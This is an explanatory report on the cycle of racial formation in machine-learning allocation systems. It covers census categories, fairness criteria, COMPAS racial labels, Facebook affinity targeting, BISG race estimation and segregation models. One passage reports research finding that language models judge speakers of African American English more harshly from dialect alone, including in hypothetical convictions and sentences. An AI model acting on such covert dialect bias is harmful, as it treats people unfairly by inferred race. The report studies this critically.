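# The cycle of racial formation in machine-learning allocation systems

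## Race as a social category and the four-step cycle

The cycle of racial formation is a theory of how racial categories and racial inequality sustain each other. Officials, employers and neighbours assign people to racial categories. People in different categories then live in different places and socialise separately, and they end up with unequal schooling, credit and treatment by the police. That inequality seems to prove that the categories reflect real differences. Sebastian Benthall and Bruce Haynes (2019), in *Racial categories in machine learning*, described this cycle to computer scientists because software now helps decide who gets a loan, a home or medical care and whom the police visit, and such software can act at any point in the cycle. The theory comes mostly from sociology, which is Haynes's field; Benthall is a computational social scientist.

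### Constructed, and real in its effects

They start from the premise that race is a social construction. Societies create the groups by setting which physical differences count, where one group stops and the next begins, and what a person may do or own as a member. Skin colour and hair texture do vary, and they run in families. But the sociologist Michael Omi writes in *The Changing Meaning of Race* that biologists, geneticists and physical anthropologists agreed long ago that race does not rest on discernible biological differences.

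Since 1790, American law had allowed a "free white person" to become a citizen by naturalization. Bhagat Singh Thind, who was born in Amritsar, India, applied, but in 1923 the Supreme Court held that he was not white. It accepted that he was "Caucasian" but reasoned that the "average man" could see a difference. Omi recounts that Asian Indians became white after the Second World War. Their leaders later sought minority status, and in 1977 the federal government moved them out of the white category again. Over those fifty-odd years, their racial label and legal standing changed although their ancestry did not.

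In *Towards a Critical Race Methodology in Algorithmic Fairness*, Hanna, Denton and colleagues (2020) write that calling race constructed means that history, political power and conquest produced it and could have produced something else. It does not mean that race is unreal.

*What is social constructionism about race?* (Neto, 2025) reviews the philosopher Adam Hochman's argument that "social constructionism about race" covers four different views. The mildest is that only the ideas and schemes of classification vary between societies, as Brazil and the United States define "Black" differently. Other writers mean that races do not exist as biological groups. Some mean nearly the opposite, that racism keeps people from intermarrying and so lets biological differences build up. Others mean that races exist as social groups defined by relations of power. Hochman thinks the label is no longer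 useful. Neto replies that it still describes a shared approach, which is to study how people come to have a race through a history that could have gone differently. The cycle needs only two of the four views, that classification can vary and that the resulting social groups are real enough for landlords and lenders to act on.

### Racial formation and racial projects

Omi and his fellow sociologist Howard Winant named the wider process "racial formation" in their 1986 book *Racial Formation in the United States*. Social, economic and political forces make and change racial categories, and racial meanings shape those forces in return. Earlier theorists had tended to reduce race to ethnicity, class or nationhood, as O'Brien notes in *The Cambridge Handbook of Sociology*. Omi and Winant treated race as a subject in its own right, neither a fixed essence nor an illusion. In their account, the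 state is not neutral, because legislatures, courts and census offices define racial groups. Social movements contest those definitions, and the definitions change.

People take part in this contest through racial projects, which interpret racial identities and at the same time organize or distribute resources "along particular racial lines". One of Omi and Winant's examples is the creation of the categories "black" and "white" in what became the United States, where neither existed before the late seventeenth century. Africans who spoke different languages and thought of themselves as Ibo or Yoruba then became "black", immigrants from many parts of Europe became "white", and the division served to justify slavery.

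A racial project is racist if it creates or reproduces structures of domination based on race, and anti-racist if it undoes or resists them. It can also be neither. Facebook's "ethnic affinity" feature used the pages and posts that users engaged with to infer whether they were African American, Hispanic or Asian American, and it let advertisers target or exclude them on that basis. Benthall and Haynes argue that the inference was a racial project but neither racist nor anti-racist, although it let advertisers run racist projects of their own, such as hiding housing advertisements from Black users. That verdict seems generous, because the feature's purpose was to supply those labels to advertisers.

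The definition of a racial project has changed slightly. In the 1994 wording, which Carbado and Harris quote in *New Racial Preferences*, a project is an effort to "re-organize and redistribute" resources. The later wording is only "organize and distribute". The later wording suits this report better because the older one would exclude a system that used racial labels but left the distribution of credit unchanged.

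Eduardo Bonilla-Silva objected in 1997 that racial formation theory concentrates on political actors and neglects the ordinary people who keep racial ideas going in conversation. Joe Feagin, according to O'Brien, objects that families pass down wealth, and with it racial advantage, long after the laws have changed. A theory in which race is always changing can, in his view, obscure how much stays the same. His point bears directly on the cycle, which is mainly a theory of how things stay as they are.

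### Two centuries of census categories

The United States has counted its people by race in every census since 1790, so its census forms are a convenient record of how much racial categories can change. Pew Research Center's *What Census Calls Us* (2020) lists the five headings used in the first census: free white males of 16 and over, free white males under 16, free white females, other free persons, and slaves. These reduce to three racial categories (white, other free persons, and slaves), although "slave" is a legal status.

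In 1850 officials added "mulatto" to the U.S. census. By 1870 the definition included anyone with a "perceptible trace of African blood", and the instructions told census takers that "important scientific results" depended on correct classification. Pew Research Center's *Race and Multiracial Americans in the U.S. Census* reports that some scientists believed people of mixed ancestry were less fertile or otherwise weak, and hoped the figures would support this belief. In 1890 Congress ordered a count by fractions. A person with three-eighths to five-eighths "black blood" was a mulatto, one with a quarter a "quadroon", and one with an eighth or any trace an "octoroon". The instructions for most censuses gave no method for telling such fractions apart. Census officials judged the 1890 results "of little value and misleading" and dropped all three categories for 1900.

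The census used "Mulatto" again in 1910 and 1920 and dropped it in 1930. Census takers that year had to count a person who was both black and white as black, "no matter how small the percentage of Negro blood". This one-drop rule did not extend to American Indian ancestry. Under the same instructions, a person of white and American Indian descent could count as white if the Indian share was very small or if the community regarded the person as white.

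The 1930 census also introduced a "Mexican" race. Mexican Americans lobbied against it with help from the Mexican government. By 1940 the census had dropped the category and again classified them as white, a status that carried more legal rights.

Until 1950, census takers decided a person's race. From 1960, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's history of the categories, most Americans reported their own. The count of American Indians rose by 255 percent between 1960 and 1990, which Omi attributes to changes in self-identification.

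The categories that most American datasets now use descend from a 1977 federal standard, Directive No. 15. The Office of Management and Budget, which sets rules for federal statistics, issued it so that agencies could exchange compatible data, and the office attributes it largely to the duty to enforce civil rights laws. The directive set out four races (American Indian or Alaskan Native, Asian or Pacific Islander, Black, White) and a separate Hispanic ethnicity. In the directive, reprinted in *Standards for the Classification of Federal Data on Race and Ethnicity* (1994), the office warned against reading the categories as "scientific or anthropological in nature". It told agencies to classify people of mixed origins by the category closest to "the individual's recognition in his community", so other people decided the category. State governments, companies and researchers adopted the same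 categories, partly because the data came in that form.

A 1997 revision let people choose more than one race, and 2.4 percent did so in the 2000 census. People still argue over the categories. Americans disagree on whether the government should ask about race at all, as Tian, Lopez and colleagues (2025) note in *Counting Race*.

### The cycle, link by link

Benthall and Haynes add an account of how racial categories persist between revisions, since change alone does not make a cycle. The account has four steps, each involving a claim that could turn out to be false.

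The cycle starts with ascription, in which someone or something, such as a clerk, a police officer or a model, assigns a person to a racial category. The label depends on the person's appearance, social class and ancestry, and on the list of categories the country uses. On this account, each label is assigned at a particular time and place by a particular person or system, and the person labeled could have received a different one. Benthall and Haynes give the example of a Latin American of European ancestry who moves to the United States and becomes Hispanic. In their account, ancestry strongly influences the label because it also shapes appearance and class, but it does not determine the label alone.

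Sorting separates people because of their racial labels. The separation can be spatial, which is segregation in the usual sense, or social, in who knows whom. Segregation alone does not establish that sorting has occurred, since it can have other causes. If Black and white families lived in different districts purely because their incomes differed, a map would look much the same, but the labels would not be causing the separation at this step, though an earlier turn of the cycle might have produced the income gap.

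In the third step, disparity, separation between groups leads to unequal opportunities and outcomes. Once groups live apart, anything that depends on where people live or whom they know, such as a good school or a tip about a job, also differs by race, even if nobody looks at a racial label. But Benthall and Haynes cite a finding that fits this step poorly. The economist Raj Chetty and colleagues compared Black and white children from two-parent families with similar incomes, education and wealth, who lived on the same city block and went to the same school. The Black children still had lower rates of upward mobility, and the difference came entirely from the men. Segregation between neighbourhoods cannot explain a gap between children on the same block. Some disparity seems to result directly from the racial label, a causal path that the four-step cycle does not include.

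The last step is reification, in which unequal outcomes lead people to treat socially made racial categories as natural properties of persons. *Racial re-inscriptions?* discusses the work of Karen and Barbara Fields, who illustrate reification with the sentence "Black southerners were segregated because of their skin color." The sentence omits the people who did the segregating and presents a trait of the people they segregated as the cause. Once the categories are confirmed in this way, officials and neighbours go on ascribing them to people, and the cycle begins again.

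Benthall and Haynes also use "reify" in a second sense. They argue that civil rights law reified the old categories because prohibiting racial discrimination required the state to keep counting people by race. But a state can keep a category in its records without treating it as natural. The 1977 directive kept racial categories while expressly rejecting the idea that they were natural. The fourth link therefore needs evidence that unequal outcomes influence what people believe, which the persistence of official labels does not provide.

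Benthall and Haynes assembled the loop from a survey of the sociological literature and did not test it. They call it an over-simplification and list it among the threats to their argument's validity. It leaves out the political contest that Omi and Winant put at the centre. Mexican Americans, for example, got rid of an official racial category within ten years by lobbying, without first having to end segregation. The steps also run at very different speeds, since a clerk can assign a label in a moment while official categories change from decade to decade.

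They use the case of Black Americans throughout, which they call particular but also paradigmatic. Their account may not fully apply to other groups. Omi observes that Asian Americans as a whole do not appear disadvantaged by race in education, income, residence or poverty rates, yet the category persists and people are still ready to treat its members as foreign. A racial category can apparently last without the economic gap that the third step produces.

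Benthall and Haynes hold that racial categories are unequal by definition and that nothing about them can therefore be fair. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some scholars find race inconceivable without hierarchy, while others think egalitarian race relations are possible. If the latter are right, the cycle could end without racial categories disappearing.

Researchers in algorithmic fairness have accepted the diagnosis more readily than the proposed remedy. Hanna and colleagues fully agree that the field has reified racial categories by not discussing them, but they hesitate over Benthall and Haynes's proposal to replace racial labels with race-like categories inferred from patterns of segregation.

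### Allocation systems and the fairness criteria

An allocation system's output determines or guides who receives a limited good or burden. Many of these systems use supervised learning, in which a program learns from past cases with known outcomes to predict the outcomes of new ones.

- X is the personal data about each applicant, such as income, past debts and postcode.
- A is the protected attribute, the column of that data that holds the group label. Here it is race, coded 0 or 1 for two groups.
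- Y is the outcome that the lender cares about. Y = 1 means that the person repays.
- Ŷ (read "Y-hat") is the model's prediction of Y. If the lender follows the model, Ŷ = 1 means a loan.

Researchers usually assume that these data are accurate and ask whether Ŷ is fair. But the cycle shapes every variable. A is the race ascribed to a person. X reflects sorting, because in a segregated city a postcode conveys information about race. A variable that does this when race itself is left out is called a proxy. Y records people's outcomes after they have had unequal opportunities. When the lender acts on Ŷ, the decision adds to the inequality that the next model will learn from.

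Benthall and Haynes set out three criteria of fairness. The oldest idea is fairness through unawareness, the rule that the decision must not use the protected attribute:

Ŷ = f(X without A)

Excluding race from the inputs to a decision does not limit how far the results may differ between groups. COMPAS, a program that courts use to predict whether defendants will reoffend, did not take race as an input, but the news organization ProPublica found that it wrongly flagged Black defendants as likely reoffenders more often than white defendants. Other researchers have contested this analysis.

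Demographic parity looks at the results instead. All groups must receive positive decisions at the same rate:

P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1)

The vertical bar means "given", so the left-hand side is the probability that a member of group 0 gets the loan. Whether anyone repays does not enter into it. Equality of opportunity brings repayment in, and requires that *qualified* people in all groups receive positive decisions at the same rate:

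P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0, Y = 1) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1, Y = 1)

A lender can satisfy either equality of opportunity or demographic parity while violating the other. Suppose that 100 people from each group apply for a loan, and that 60 in group 0 and 40 in group 1 would repay. A lender who approves 45 of the good payers in group 0 and 30 of those in group 1, and nobody else, satisfies equality of opportunity, because three quarters of the good payers in each group get a loan. But the approval rates are 45 and 30 percent, which violates demographic parity. A lender who instead approves 50 people from each group, including as many good payers as possible, satisfies demographic parity. But all 40 good payers in group 1 then get a loan and only 50 of the 60 in group 0 do, which violates equality of opportunity.

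Both conditions are fairness constraints in the strict sense, because they make some statistic of the decisions equal across the groups in A. They can be no better than the group labels recorded in A. In the COMPAS dispute, the racial labels came from the Broward County Sheriff's Office in Florida, which recorded defendants as black, white, Hispanic, Asian or Native American, and in 343 cases as "Other". Jeff Larson, one of the ProPublica reporters, told Hanna and colleagues that he did not know how the county had arrived at these labels. Researchers have since used this dataset in a large literature on fair prediction.

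How much this matters depends on which links of the cycle have good evidence, because a cycle with one weak link may not be a cycle at all. Where the links do hold, it is harder to say what a constraint defined on A can achieve as a remedy if A is itself a product of the cycle.

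## How people are assigned to racial categories

A data column headed "race" may hold a label that someone else assigned, which is ascription, the first step of the cycle. It may instead hold the category people chose for themselves, or one that a program predicted from their surnames. These labels agree for most people, but where they differ, the choice of label can change the size of a measured disparity.

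### What a "race" column can measure

The sociologist Wendy Roth treats race as a set of related variables. Hanna and colleagues adapted her list for algorithmic fairness researchers, and their version gives the outcomes that each variable may be suitable for studying.

| Variable | What it is | Usual measure | Outcomes it may suit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Racial identity | People's own sense of their race, with no list to choose from | Open question | Voting, political mobilization, social networks, choice of where to live |
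| Racial self-classification | The box people tick on a form | Closed question | Population change, vital statistics, rates of disease |
| Observed race, by appearance | The race others see at first glance | Interviewer classifies on sight | Racial profiling, discrimination in public places |
| Observed race, by interaction | The race others infer once they also know a person's speech, accent or surname | Interviewer classifies after talking | Discrimination in work and housing |
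| Reflected race | The race people believe others take them for | "What race do most people think you are?" | Perceived discrimination, how people come to identify themselves |
| Phenotype | Skin colour, hair and facial features | Interviewer's rating or a colour scale | Discrimination, segregation, criminal justice, health care |

A study that uses the wrong measure of race can understate a disparity. For example, a man who ticks "Black" on forms but whom police officers usually take for white runs little risk of racial profiling. If a study of profiling groups drivers by the box they tick, he counts as a Black driver whom the police leave alone, and the measured effect of profiling shrinks. Self-identification would be a better measure for a study of voting.

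Strictly, only observed race is ascription, but other people's judgements affect the rest of the list too. The government decides which boxes the form offers. People also learn what race others take them to be, and Hanna and colleagues note that this influences but does not determine how they identify themselves. Software that analyses photographs can use only appearance, which makes observed race and phenotype practically the same for it.

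### Phenotype, class and ancestry

Benthall and Haynes name three causes of the label that a person receives: phenotype, social class and ancestry.

Phenotype is the most obvious basis for assigning people to racial categories, since observers start from what they can see. But skin colour varies widely within each category, and among people whom others identify as Black, schools and courts treat those with lighter skin more favourably. A data column that codes everyone as Black or not Black hides this difference. When Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested how well commercial programs recognised the gender of faces, they sorted their photographs by skin type partly because they considered racial labels too unstable.

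Class is harder to separate from the other two causes, because parents pass on money and social connections along with their looks. *Race and Ethnicity (Mis)measurement in the U.S. Criminal Justice System* (Finlay, Luh and Mueller-Smith, 2024) cites some direct evidence that observers respond to class: research in which a person's clothing and occupation affected the race that others perceived. Researchers dispute whether events such as imprisonment also change a person's recorded race.

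Most people mean ancestry when they speak of someone's "real" race, and the official American definitions refer to it, though inconsistently. The definition of a Black person requires ancestry from "any of the black racial groups of Africa", which is circular, while the definition of a Hispanic person refers to countries. The choice of categories also varies by country. Benthall and Haynes cite the sociologist Mara Loveman, who found that Latin American nations with a history of slavery commonly use a Black category, whereas those without that history organise themselves more around Indigenous descent.

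Benthall and Haynes therefore recommend recording who assigned each racial label in a dataset, when, and in what circumstances. This takes little work, and the best-known dataset in algorithmic fairness shows what happens when this information is missing.

### The police labels in the COMPAS debate

Both sides of the COMPAS dispute relied on racial labels from the Broward County Sheriff's Office. The office gave reporters two years of scores, for 18,610 people, according to ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*. The office's list of races resembles the census categories, but it omits Pacific Islander and treats "Hispanic" as a race. Hanna and colleagues suspect that the 1977 federal directive explains the list but could not confirm this.

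It is also unclear who assigned each defendant a category from the list. An officer may have judged the defendant's race by eye at the arrest, a clerk may have copied it from a state record, or someone at the jail may have asked the defendant. Police forces use all of these methods, and the sociologist Pamela Oliver told Hanna and colleagues that in Wisconsin one person's race can differ between records in the same jurisdiction. ProPublica also does not explain in its account how the office classified a defendant who was both Black and Hispanic, although the list required choosing one.

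Evidence from elsewhere in Florida suggests that officers judge race by eye. Defence lawyers from across the state told the Miami Herald that officers generally record the race they perceive without asking the person they arrest. WLRN (2026), a public radio station, reports that officers also record the race they perceive at traffic stops. It reviewed one state trooper's citations and arrests and found 87 drivers whom he had recorded as white, including six with the surname Hernandez, four Martinez and four Cruz. Under the federal standard a Hispanic person can also be white, so these labels are not necessarily wrong. But in a dataset like Broward's, where Hispanic and white are alternatives, a Hispanic driver recorded as white is not counted as Hispanic. None of this evidence comes from the Broward sheriff's own records.

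The best national evidence comes from Finlay and colleagues. They interviewed seven people who knew how police, courts and prisons manage their records, and read five sets of official procedures. This small convenience sample covered eight states. They found that a person's racial label usually starts in the police incident report, where the arresting officer describes the suspect soon after the arrest. The report then goes to the jail, the prosecutor and the court. Court staff have little reason to check the label, because using race in a decision could break civil rights law. Correcting it takes formal paperwork, and prosecutors may be reluctant to contradict the original report in case the defence argues that the police had the wrong person. Prisons take more care, because they use race and ethnicity to keep rival gangs apart.

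Finlay and colleagues then linked court and prison records to census and Social Security data, in which most people had reported their own race or a relative had done so. The labels in the two sets of records disagreed for 17 percent of defendants and 10 percent of prison inmates. The agencies recorded more than 96 percent of Black people as Black and more than 94 percent of white people as white, but courts recorded only 15 to 16 percent of Hispanic people as Hispanic, and prisons 67 percent. The agencies recorded only slightly over a quarter of Asian Americans and Pacific Islanders as such. Some of the gap for Hispanic people probably comes from the method, because Finlay and colleagues gave priority to "Hispanic" when a person's census and Social Security labels conflicted with no majority. But the gap is too wide for this to explain most of it.

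These figures are evidence against a strong reading of Benthall and Haynes's view that each label could have turned out differently. Officers and defendants almost always agree on the label for Black Americans, who are Benthall and Haynes's main case. In the present-day United States, assigned labels look stable for Black people and unstable mainly for Hispanic, Asian and Native American people.

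The Florida courts are among those that Finlay and colleagues studied. If Broward resembles the rest of their sample, its "Black" column is fairly dependable but its "white" column is more mixed, because 13 to 20 percent of the people whom agencies recorded as white had another label in the census data. ProPublica's comparison of Black and white defendants would then have included some Hispanic people in the white group. The problem is worse for *The Biased Algorithm* (Hamilton 2019), which used the same records to compare Hispanic defendants with everyone else and found that COMPAS predicted reoffending less accurately for the Hispanic group. If Broward's officers recorded many Hispanic people as white, some of the people Hamilton wanted to study were in her comparison group. That would hide part of the difference in accuracy if officers missed people at random. If officers recognized only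 those with a strong accent, for example, the difference could look either smaller or larger than it was.

An officer's label is not necessarily wrong if the defendant would have chosen a different one. According to Roth, observed race is the right variable for studying how the police treat people. But combining it with another measure of race can distort statistics. An imprisonment rate is the number of prisoners in a group, often as classified by officials, divided by the group's population in the census. When Finlay and colleagues adjusted the prisoner counts to match census labels, they found that federal figures since 2010 may have understated the imprisonment rate of American Indians and Alaska Natives by 46 percent.

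Officers may also have a reason to record someone's race incorrectly. Finlay and colleagues cite accusations that some police agencies deliberately did this to defeat checks on racial profiling. If the accusations are true, the agencies' data would show less profiling than there was.

### Facebook's affinity categories

Facebook assigned users "ethnic affinity" labels, later called "multicultural affinity", based on their behaviour on the site. During the controversy over housing advertisements, company representatives insisted that affinity was not the same as race, because it did not depend on how people identified themselves.

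The label did not have to match a user's identity. A white user who followed many Black musicians might well have fallen into the African American group. The cycle requires only that someone assigns a label and that others then treat the person accordingly. An advertiser who excluded the African American group from a housing advertisement excluded that white user along with the Black users whom the advertiser presumably had in mind. The excluded users generally had no occasion to object, since they would not have noticed that the advertisement was missing.

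The closest of Roth's variables to this case, though not an exact match, is observed race based on interaction, which an interviewer judges from cues such as accent. Here a program classified users from their clicks. The important difference is that one inference rule labelled users across the whole country at once.

The Fair Housing Act of 1968 prohibits racial exclusion in housing advertisements. After ProPublica reported on the feature, the housing secretary, Ben Carson, ordered an investigation. Facebook withdrew the feature and asked more advertisers to certify that they did not discriminate. The information behind the label remained, and Benthall and Haynes report that Till Speicher and colleagues later found other ways advertisers could discriminate on the platform, deliberately or by accident.

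### Estimating race from a surname and an address

American credit card companies and car lenders must show that they do not discriminate by race, but the law generally bars them from asking applicants what race they are. Regulators therefore have to estimate it. The usual method is Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), which health researchers developed in the late 2000s to study disparities in medical care. It uses census data to find the share of people with a person's surname who belong to each racial group, then adjusts those shares for the racial makeup of the person's neighbourhood.

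With only two groups, the formula is:

P(Black | surname, tract) = P(Black | surname) × P(tract | Black) ÷ [P(Black | surname) × P(tract | Black) + P(white | surname) × P(tract | white)]

A tract is a small census area. P(tract | Black) is the share of the country's Black residents who live in that tract, and P(tract | white) is the corresponding share of white residents.

Suppose that 40 percent of the people with a certain surname are Black and 60 percent are white. One of them lives in a tract that holds 0.04 percent of all Black residents and 0.01 percent of all white residents. Only the ratio of these shares, 4 to 1, matters. The weight for Black is 0.40 × 4 = 1.6, and the weight for white is 0.60 × 1 = 0.6. The estimated probability that this person is Black is therefore 1.6 ÷ (1.6 + 0.6), or about 73 percent.

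If the same person lived in a tract where the ratio is 1 to 4, the estimate would fall to 14 percent, although the name and ancestry would be the same. If Black and white people had spread evenly over the country, every tract would hold the same share of the country's Black population as of its white population. The ratio would then always be 1, and the estimate would stay at 40 percent wherever the person lived. The address helps only because housing is segregated, so in the terms of the cycle, past sorting makes new ascription possible.

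BISG also assumes that surname and address are independent within each racial group. This assumption fails where, for example, Black immigrants from one country share certain surnames and settle in the same few districts. And because the census mostly records self-classification, BISG estimates how people would classify themselves. A loan officer who discriminates responds to the race they perceive, which may differ from the applicant's own classification.

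### How estimated labels distort a disparity

Analysts commonly use thresholding to turn a person's estimated racial probabilities into a label. They pick a cutoff, treat everyone above it as a member of the group, and drop people who don't meet the cutoff for any group. In *Fairness Under Unawareness*, Chen, Kallus and colleagues (2018) showed why this can give badly wrong results and proposed weighting as an alternative. Under weighting, a person with a 73 percent probability of being Black and a 27 percent probability of being white counts as 0.73 of a Black applicant and 0.27 of a white one.

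In one example, a town has two neighbourhoods. The high-income one has 70 white and 30 Black applicants, and the low-income one has 30 white and 70 Black. The analyst sees only addresses. Thresholding with a cutoff of one half labels everyone in the high-income neighbourhood white and everyone in the low-income one Black.

| Lender | True gap in approval rates | Gap by thresholding | Gap by weighting |
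|---|---|---|---|
| Approves everyone with a high income and nobody else | 40 points | 100 points | 40 points |
| Favours Black applicants at each income level, but high incomes overall | 10 points | 46 points | 18 points |
| Approves every white applicant and no Black applicant | 100 points | 40 points | 16 points |

The true and thresholded gaps for the first two lenders come from Chen and colleagues, and the remaining figures follow from their formulas. Thresholding makes the first lender look far worse than it is, because the 30 Black applicants it approved are counted as white and the 30 white applicants it refused are counted as Black. The third lender discriminates as much as a lender can, and both methods make it look much better than it is. Address-based estimates detect unequal treatment of different neighbourhoods well but are poor at detecting unequal treatment of people within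 the same neighbourhood, which is what a regulator looking for racial discrimination most needs to find.

Better statistics cannot fully fix this. The third lender approves 70 of the 100 applicants in the first neighbourhood and 30 of the 100 in the second. Another lender could reach the same totals by approving 70 percent of both races in the first and 30 percent of both in the second, which would make the true racial gap only 16 points. A lender that prioritised Black applicants could also reach those totals, approving 60 percent of Black and 40 percent of white applicants overall. All three lenders would have identical approval records by address. *Assessing Algorithmic Fairness with Unobserved Protected Class Using Data Combination* (2019) shows more generally that data containing only proxies for race are usually not enough to determine a disparity.

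Errors also occur in real data, though they are less extreme. Chen and colleagues studied about 17 million mortgage applications from 2011 and 2012 in which applicants had reported their own race. The public files contain no names, so they estimated race from the census tract alone. Thresholding overstated the gaps in approval between white applicants and Black or Hispanic ones, and weighting understated them. Lowering the cutoff reduced the overstatement, but only because two opposite errors happened to offset each other more closely. At a 90 percent cutoff, 63 percent of applicants received no label and dropped out of the analysis. Full BISG also uses surnames, so its errors may differ in size.

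BISG estimates supported a $98 million fine against a large car lender, and critics attacked the fine because they said the method exaggerates disparities. The mortgage results give that criticism some support when the method is used with thresholding, but they also show that a regulator who switched to weighting could easily err in the lender's favour.

### Labelling a person and measuring a group

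An estimate that is wrong about many individuals can still be useful for a group total. In *Algorithmic Gender Prediction Is Illegitimate, But Gender Imputation Can Yield Valid Measurements*, Dong and Wang (2026) separate two objections that critics often combine: that a program has no standing to tell people what they are, and that its output is useless as a measurement. They accept the first objection in every case of gender prediction, because prediction restricts people's freedom to determine their own gender, but they deny that the output is always useless. They use "imputation" to mean prediction done only to audit an existing system and draw conclusions about groups.

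Their argument concerns gender, and they say only that much of it may apply to race. But they use BISG as an example throughout, and the part about measurement applies easily to race. If a landlord turns away applicants with Black-sounding names, an auditor needs the perceived race of each name, which a program can estimate without data on how any applicant identifies. The part about standing fits race less well. Most Americans do not think a person may choose a race regardless of ancestry, so a right to determine one's own race is harder to assume. Objections to racial prediction would therefore have to rest more on what people do with the label.

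The distinction is also weakest there in practice. Dong and Wang acknowledge that an advertiser could target individuals with BISG, a tool that researchers built to study unequal health care, using the same calculation as an auditor. They recommend using imputation only where it helps against discrimination in a way no other reasonable method can, and linking records to self-reported data where possible. This seems right for race. An advertiser who uses the same probabilities to choose an audience sorts people, which an auditor who publishes one figure for a whole lender does not do.

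### Models that infer race without a label

BISG is designed to estimate race, but models can also pick up race from data that seem unrelated to it. *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging* (Gichoya and colleagues, 2022) describes image models trained to predict patients' self-reported race from their scans alone. Given two X-rays, one from a patient of a particular race and one from a patient of another race, the models correctly ranked which was more likely to be from the first patient's group 91 to 99 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance. They still did well on images that the researchers had cropped or degraded, often where clinical experts could not identify the patient's race at all.

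The researchers could not determine how the models predicted race. Body-mass index predicted race hardly better than chance (0.55), and breast density and the pattern of disease did only slightly better (0.61 each). Patients of different races differ on average in ancestry, where they live and what care they have received, and a model can use any trace that these leave in an image. The models' success therefore does not show that they had found a biological essence of race. The experiment shows only that a model can learn to predict race when someone trains it to. A model trained to find pneumonia may carry the same information without using it.

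In *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (2024), Valentin Hofmann and colleagues gave language models texts in African American English and in standard American English and asked for judgements about the speakers, without mentioning race. The stereotypes the models attached to speakers of African American English were more negative than any about African Americans that psychologists had recorded from human subjects. The models were also more likely to match these speakers with less prestigious jobs and, in hypothetical trials, to convict them and sentence them to death. When the researchers named African Americans explicitly, the models' descriptions were much more favourable. Training on human feedback widened the gap between these descriptions and the judgements based on dialect.

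This result goes further than the X-ray result because the inference changed the models' decisions. Nobody had asked for a racial label, and none appears in the output for an auditor to find. But the cases were hypothetical, and developers have since replaced the models several times, so the size of the effect in current systems is uncertain. Dialect is still plainly visible in whatever a person types.

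### How fairness researchers define race

Researchers who test models for racial bias also have to choose categories. Abdu, Pasquetto and Jacobs (2023), in *An Empirical Analysis of Racial Categories in the Algorithmic Fairness Literature*, read 60 papers that discussed both race and fairness from the 2018 to 2020 meetings of FAccT, the field's main conference. Twenty-four did not define racial categories, and 12 left them abstract so that a user could put in any group. The other 24 named specific categories, using 14 different schemes between them.

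Eleven of the 24 papers compared only Black and white people. Others divided people into white and non-white, or into Black and non-Black. An Asian American would be grouped with Black people under the first division, grouped with white people under the second, and excluded from a study of only Black and white people. Eight papers used more than two races, and no paper used the exact census categories. Only three explained how they had classified people of more than one race. One labeled them "mixed", one put them under "other", and one left them out.

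Only 13 of the 60 papers gave any reason for their choice. The reason was often convenience, because the data came that way or the algorithm could handle only two groups. One paper had no data on any sensitive attribute and used the first two-valued column in the dataset as a substitute. This is defensible for checking whether an algorithm satisfies an equation, but it becomes a problem when other people read the result as evidence about racial fairness.

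Abdu and colleagues caution that their results may not hold outside the sample, and one of them did all the coding. The papers they reviewed come from the conference's first years, before most of the criticism of racial categories had appeared. A newer and much larger survey, Silva and Oduro's *Whose Safety?* (2026), measured how often AI papers focus on race. Silva and Oduro used language models to classify the titles and abstracts of 69,290 papers from ten AI conferences between 2020 and 2025. They identified 254 as focused on race, fewer than four in a thousand, and 55 percent of those appeared at three ethics conferences that publish 2.5 percent of all the papers. They did not record which racial categories the papers used, so their count cannot show whether authors now explain their choices any better than they did in 2020.

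## How people are sorted in space and in social networks

Racial labels separate people only when someone acts on them, as officials, lenders, estate agents and households in American cities have all done. Advertising systems and language models now learn from data that reflects the resulting segregation.

### Law, lending and individual choice

Some separation came directly from law. In 1910 Baltimore passed an ordinance that divided residential blocks between white and Black residents, and other cities copied it until the Supreme Court struck down such laws in 1917. White owners relied instead on deed covenants that barred later sale to Black buyers, which courts enforced until 1948. Both depended on ascription, since someone had to decide who counted as Black before either could keep that person out.

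Lending also separated people by race. From 1934 the Federal Housing Administration insured mortgages, which made them cheaper, but in its manual it instructed valuers to mark down racially mixed districts. Refusing credit to whole districts became known as redlining. Its effects persist because a family that could not buy a house in 1950 had no house to leave to its children. Their descendants may live apart from white families today simply because they have less money.

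The Fair Housing Act of 1968 prohibits refusing to sell or rent to people because of their race. It also covers steering, in which an agent directs buyers to different areas based on their observed race. Buyers can hardly detect steering because they don't see the homes the agent shows other people. Fair housing groups therefore send pairs of testers to the same agent and compare the recommendations they receive. The testers in each pair have similar finances and needs but differ in race.

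Households also choose where to live, and some consider the race of their neighbours. No law regulates that choice, and the combined effect of many such choices is hard to predict from what any one household wants.

### Schelling's model

The economist Thomas Schelling isolated this last cause, individual choice, in *Dynamic Models of Segregation* (1971) by leaving out organized discrimination and differences in income.

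In the best-known version, two groups live on a grid like a chessboard, with some squares empty. Each person has up to eight neighbours and is content if at least a certain share of them, say one third, belong to the same group as that person. Anyone who is not content moves to an empty square where they would be. The process repeats until nobody wants to move.

Each move changes the share of same-group neighbours for other people. Suppose a woman stays only if at least 30 percent of her neighbours are from her own group. She has eight neighbours, and three of them are, or 37.5 percent, so she stays. If one of the three leaves and the square stays empty, she has two out of seven, or 29 percent, and she leaves too. Her departure lowers the share for the members of her group who lived beside her, and her arrival elsewhere raises it in a district that already suited her group. In typical computer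 runs with this threshold, people end up with about 70 percent of their neighbours from their own group, although nobody in the model wanted that and everyone would have accepted being in a local minority.

The model shows that mild preferences are enough to produce strong segregation, so segregation can persist after a government has abolished every discriminatory rule. But it cannot show that mild preferences caused the segregation in Chicago or Detroit. It has no prices, lenders or real estate agents, and anyone can move to any empty square. It also assumes that both groups have the same preferences. When Reynolds Farley and other sociologists surveyed the Detroit area in 1976, most Black respondents favoured evenly mixed neighbourhoods, while many white respondents said they would be uncomfortable in one. The model also takes the group labels as given, so it covers only one part of the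 cycle.

### The dissimilarity index

The most common measure of spatial segregation is the dissimilarity index, D. For white and Black residents of a city divided into tracts, Benthall and Haynes give it as:

D = ½ Σ |wᵢ/W − bᵢ/B|

Here wᵢ and bᵢ are the numbers of white and Black residents in tract i, and W and B are the city totals. For each tract, the formula compares the tract's share of the city's white residents with its share of the city's Black residents. The index is 0 if the two shares match in every tract and 1 if no tract contains both groups.

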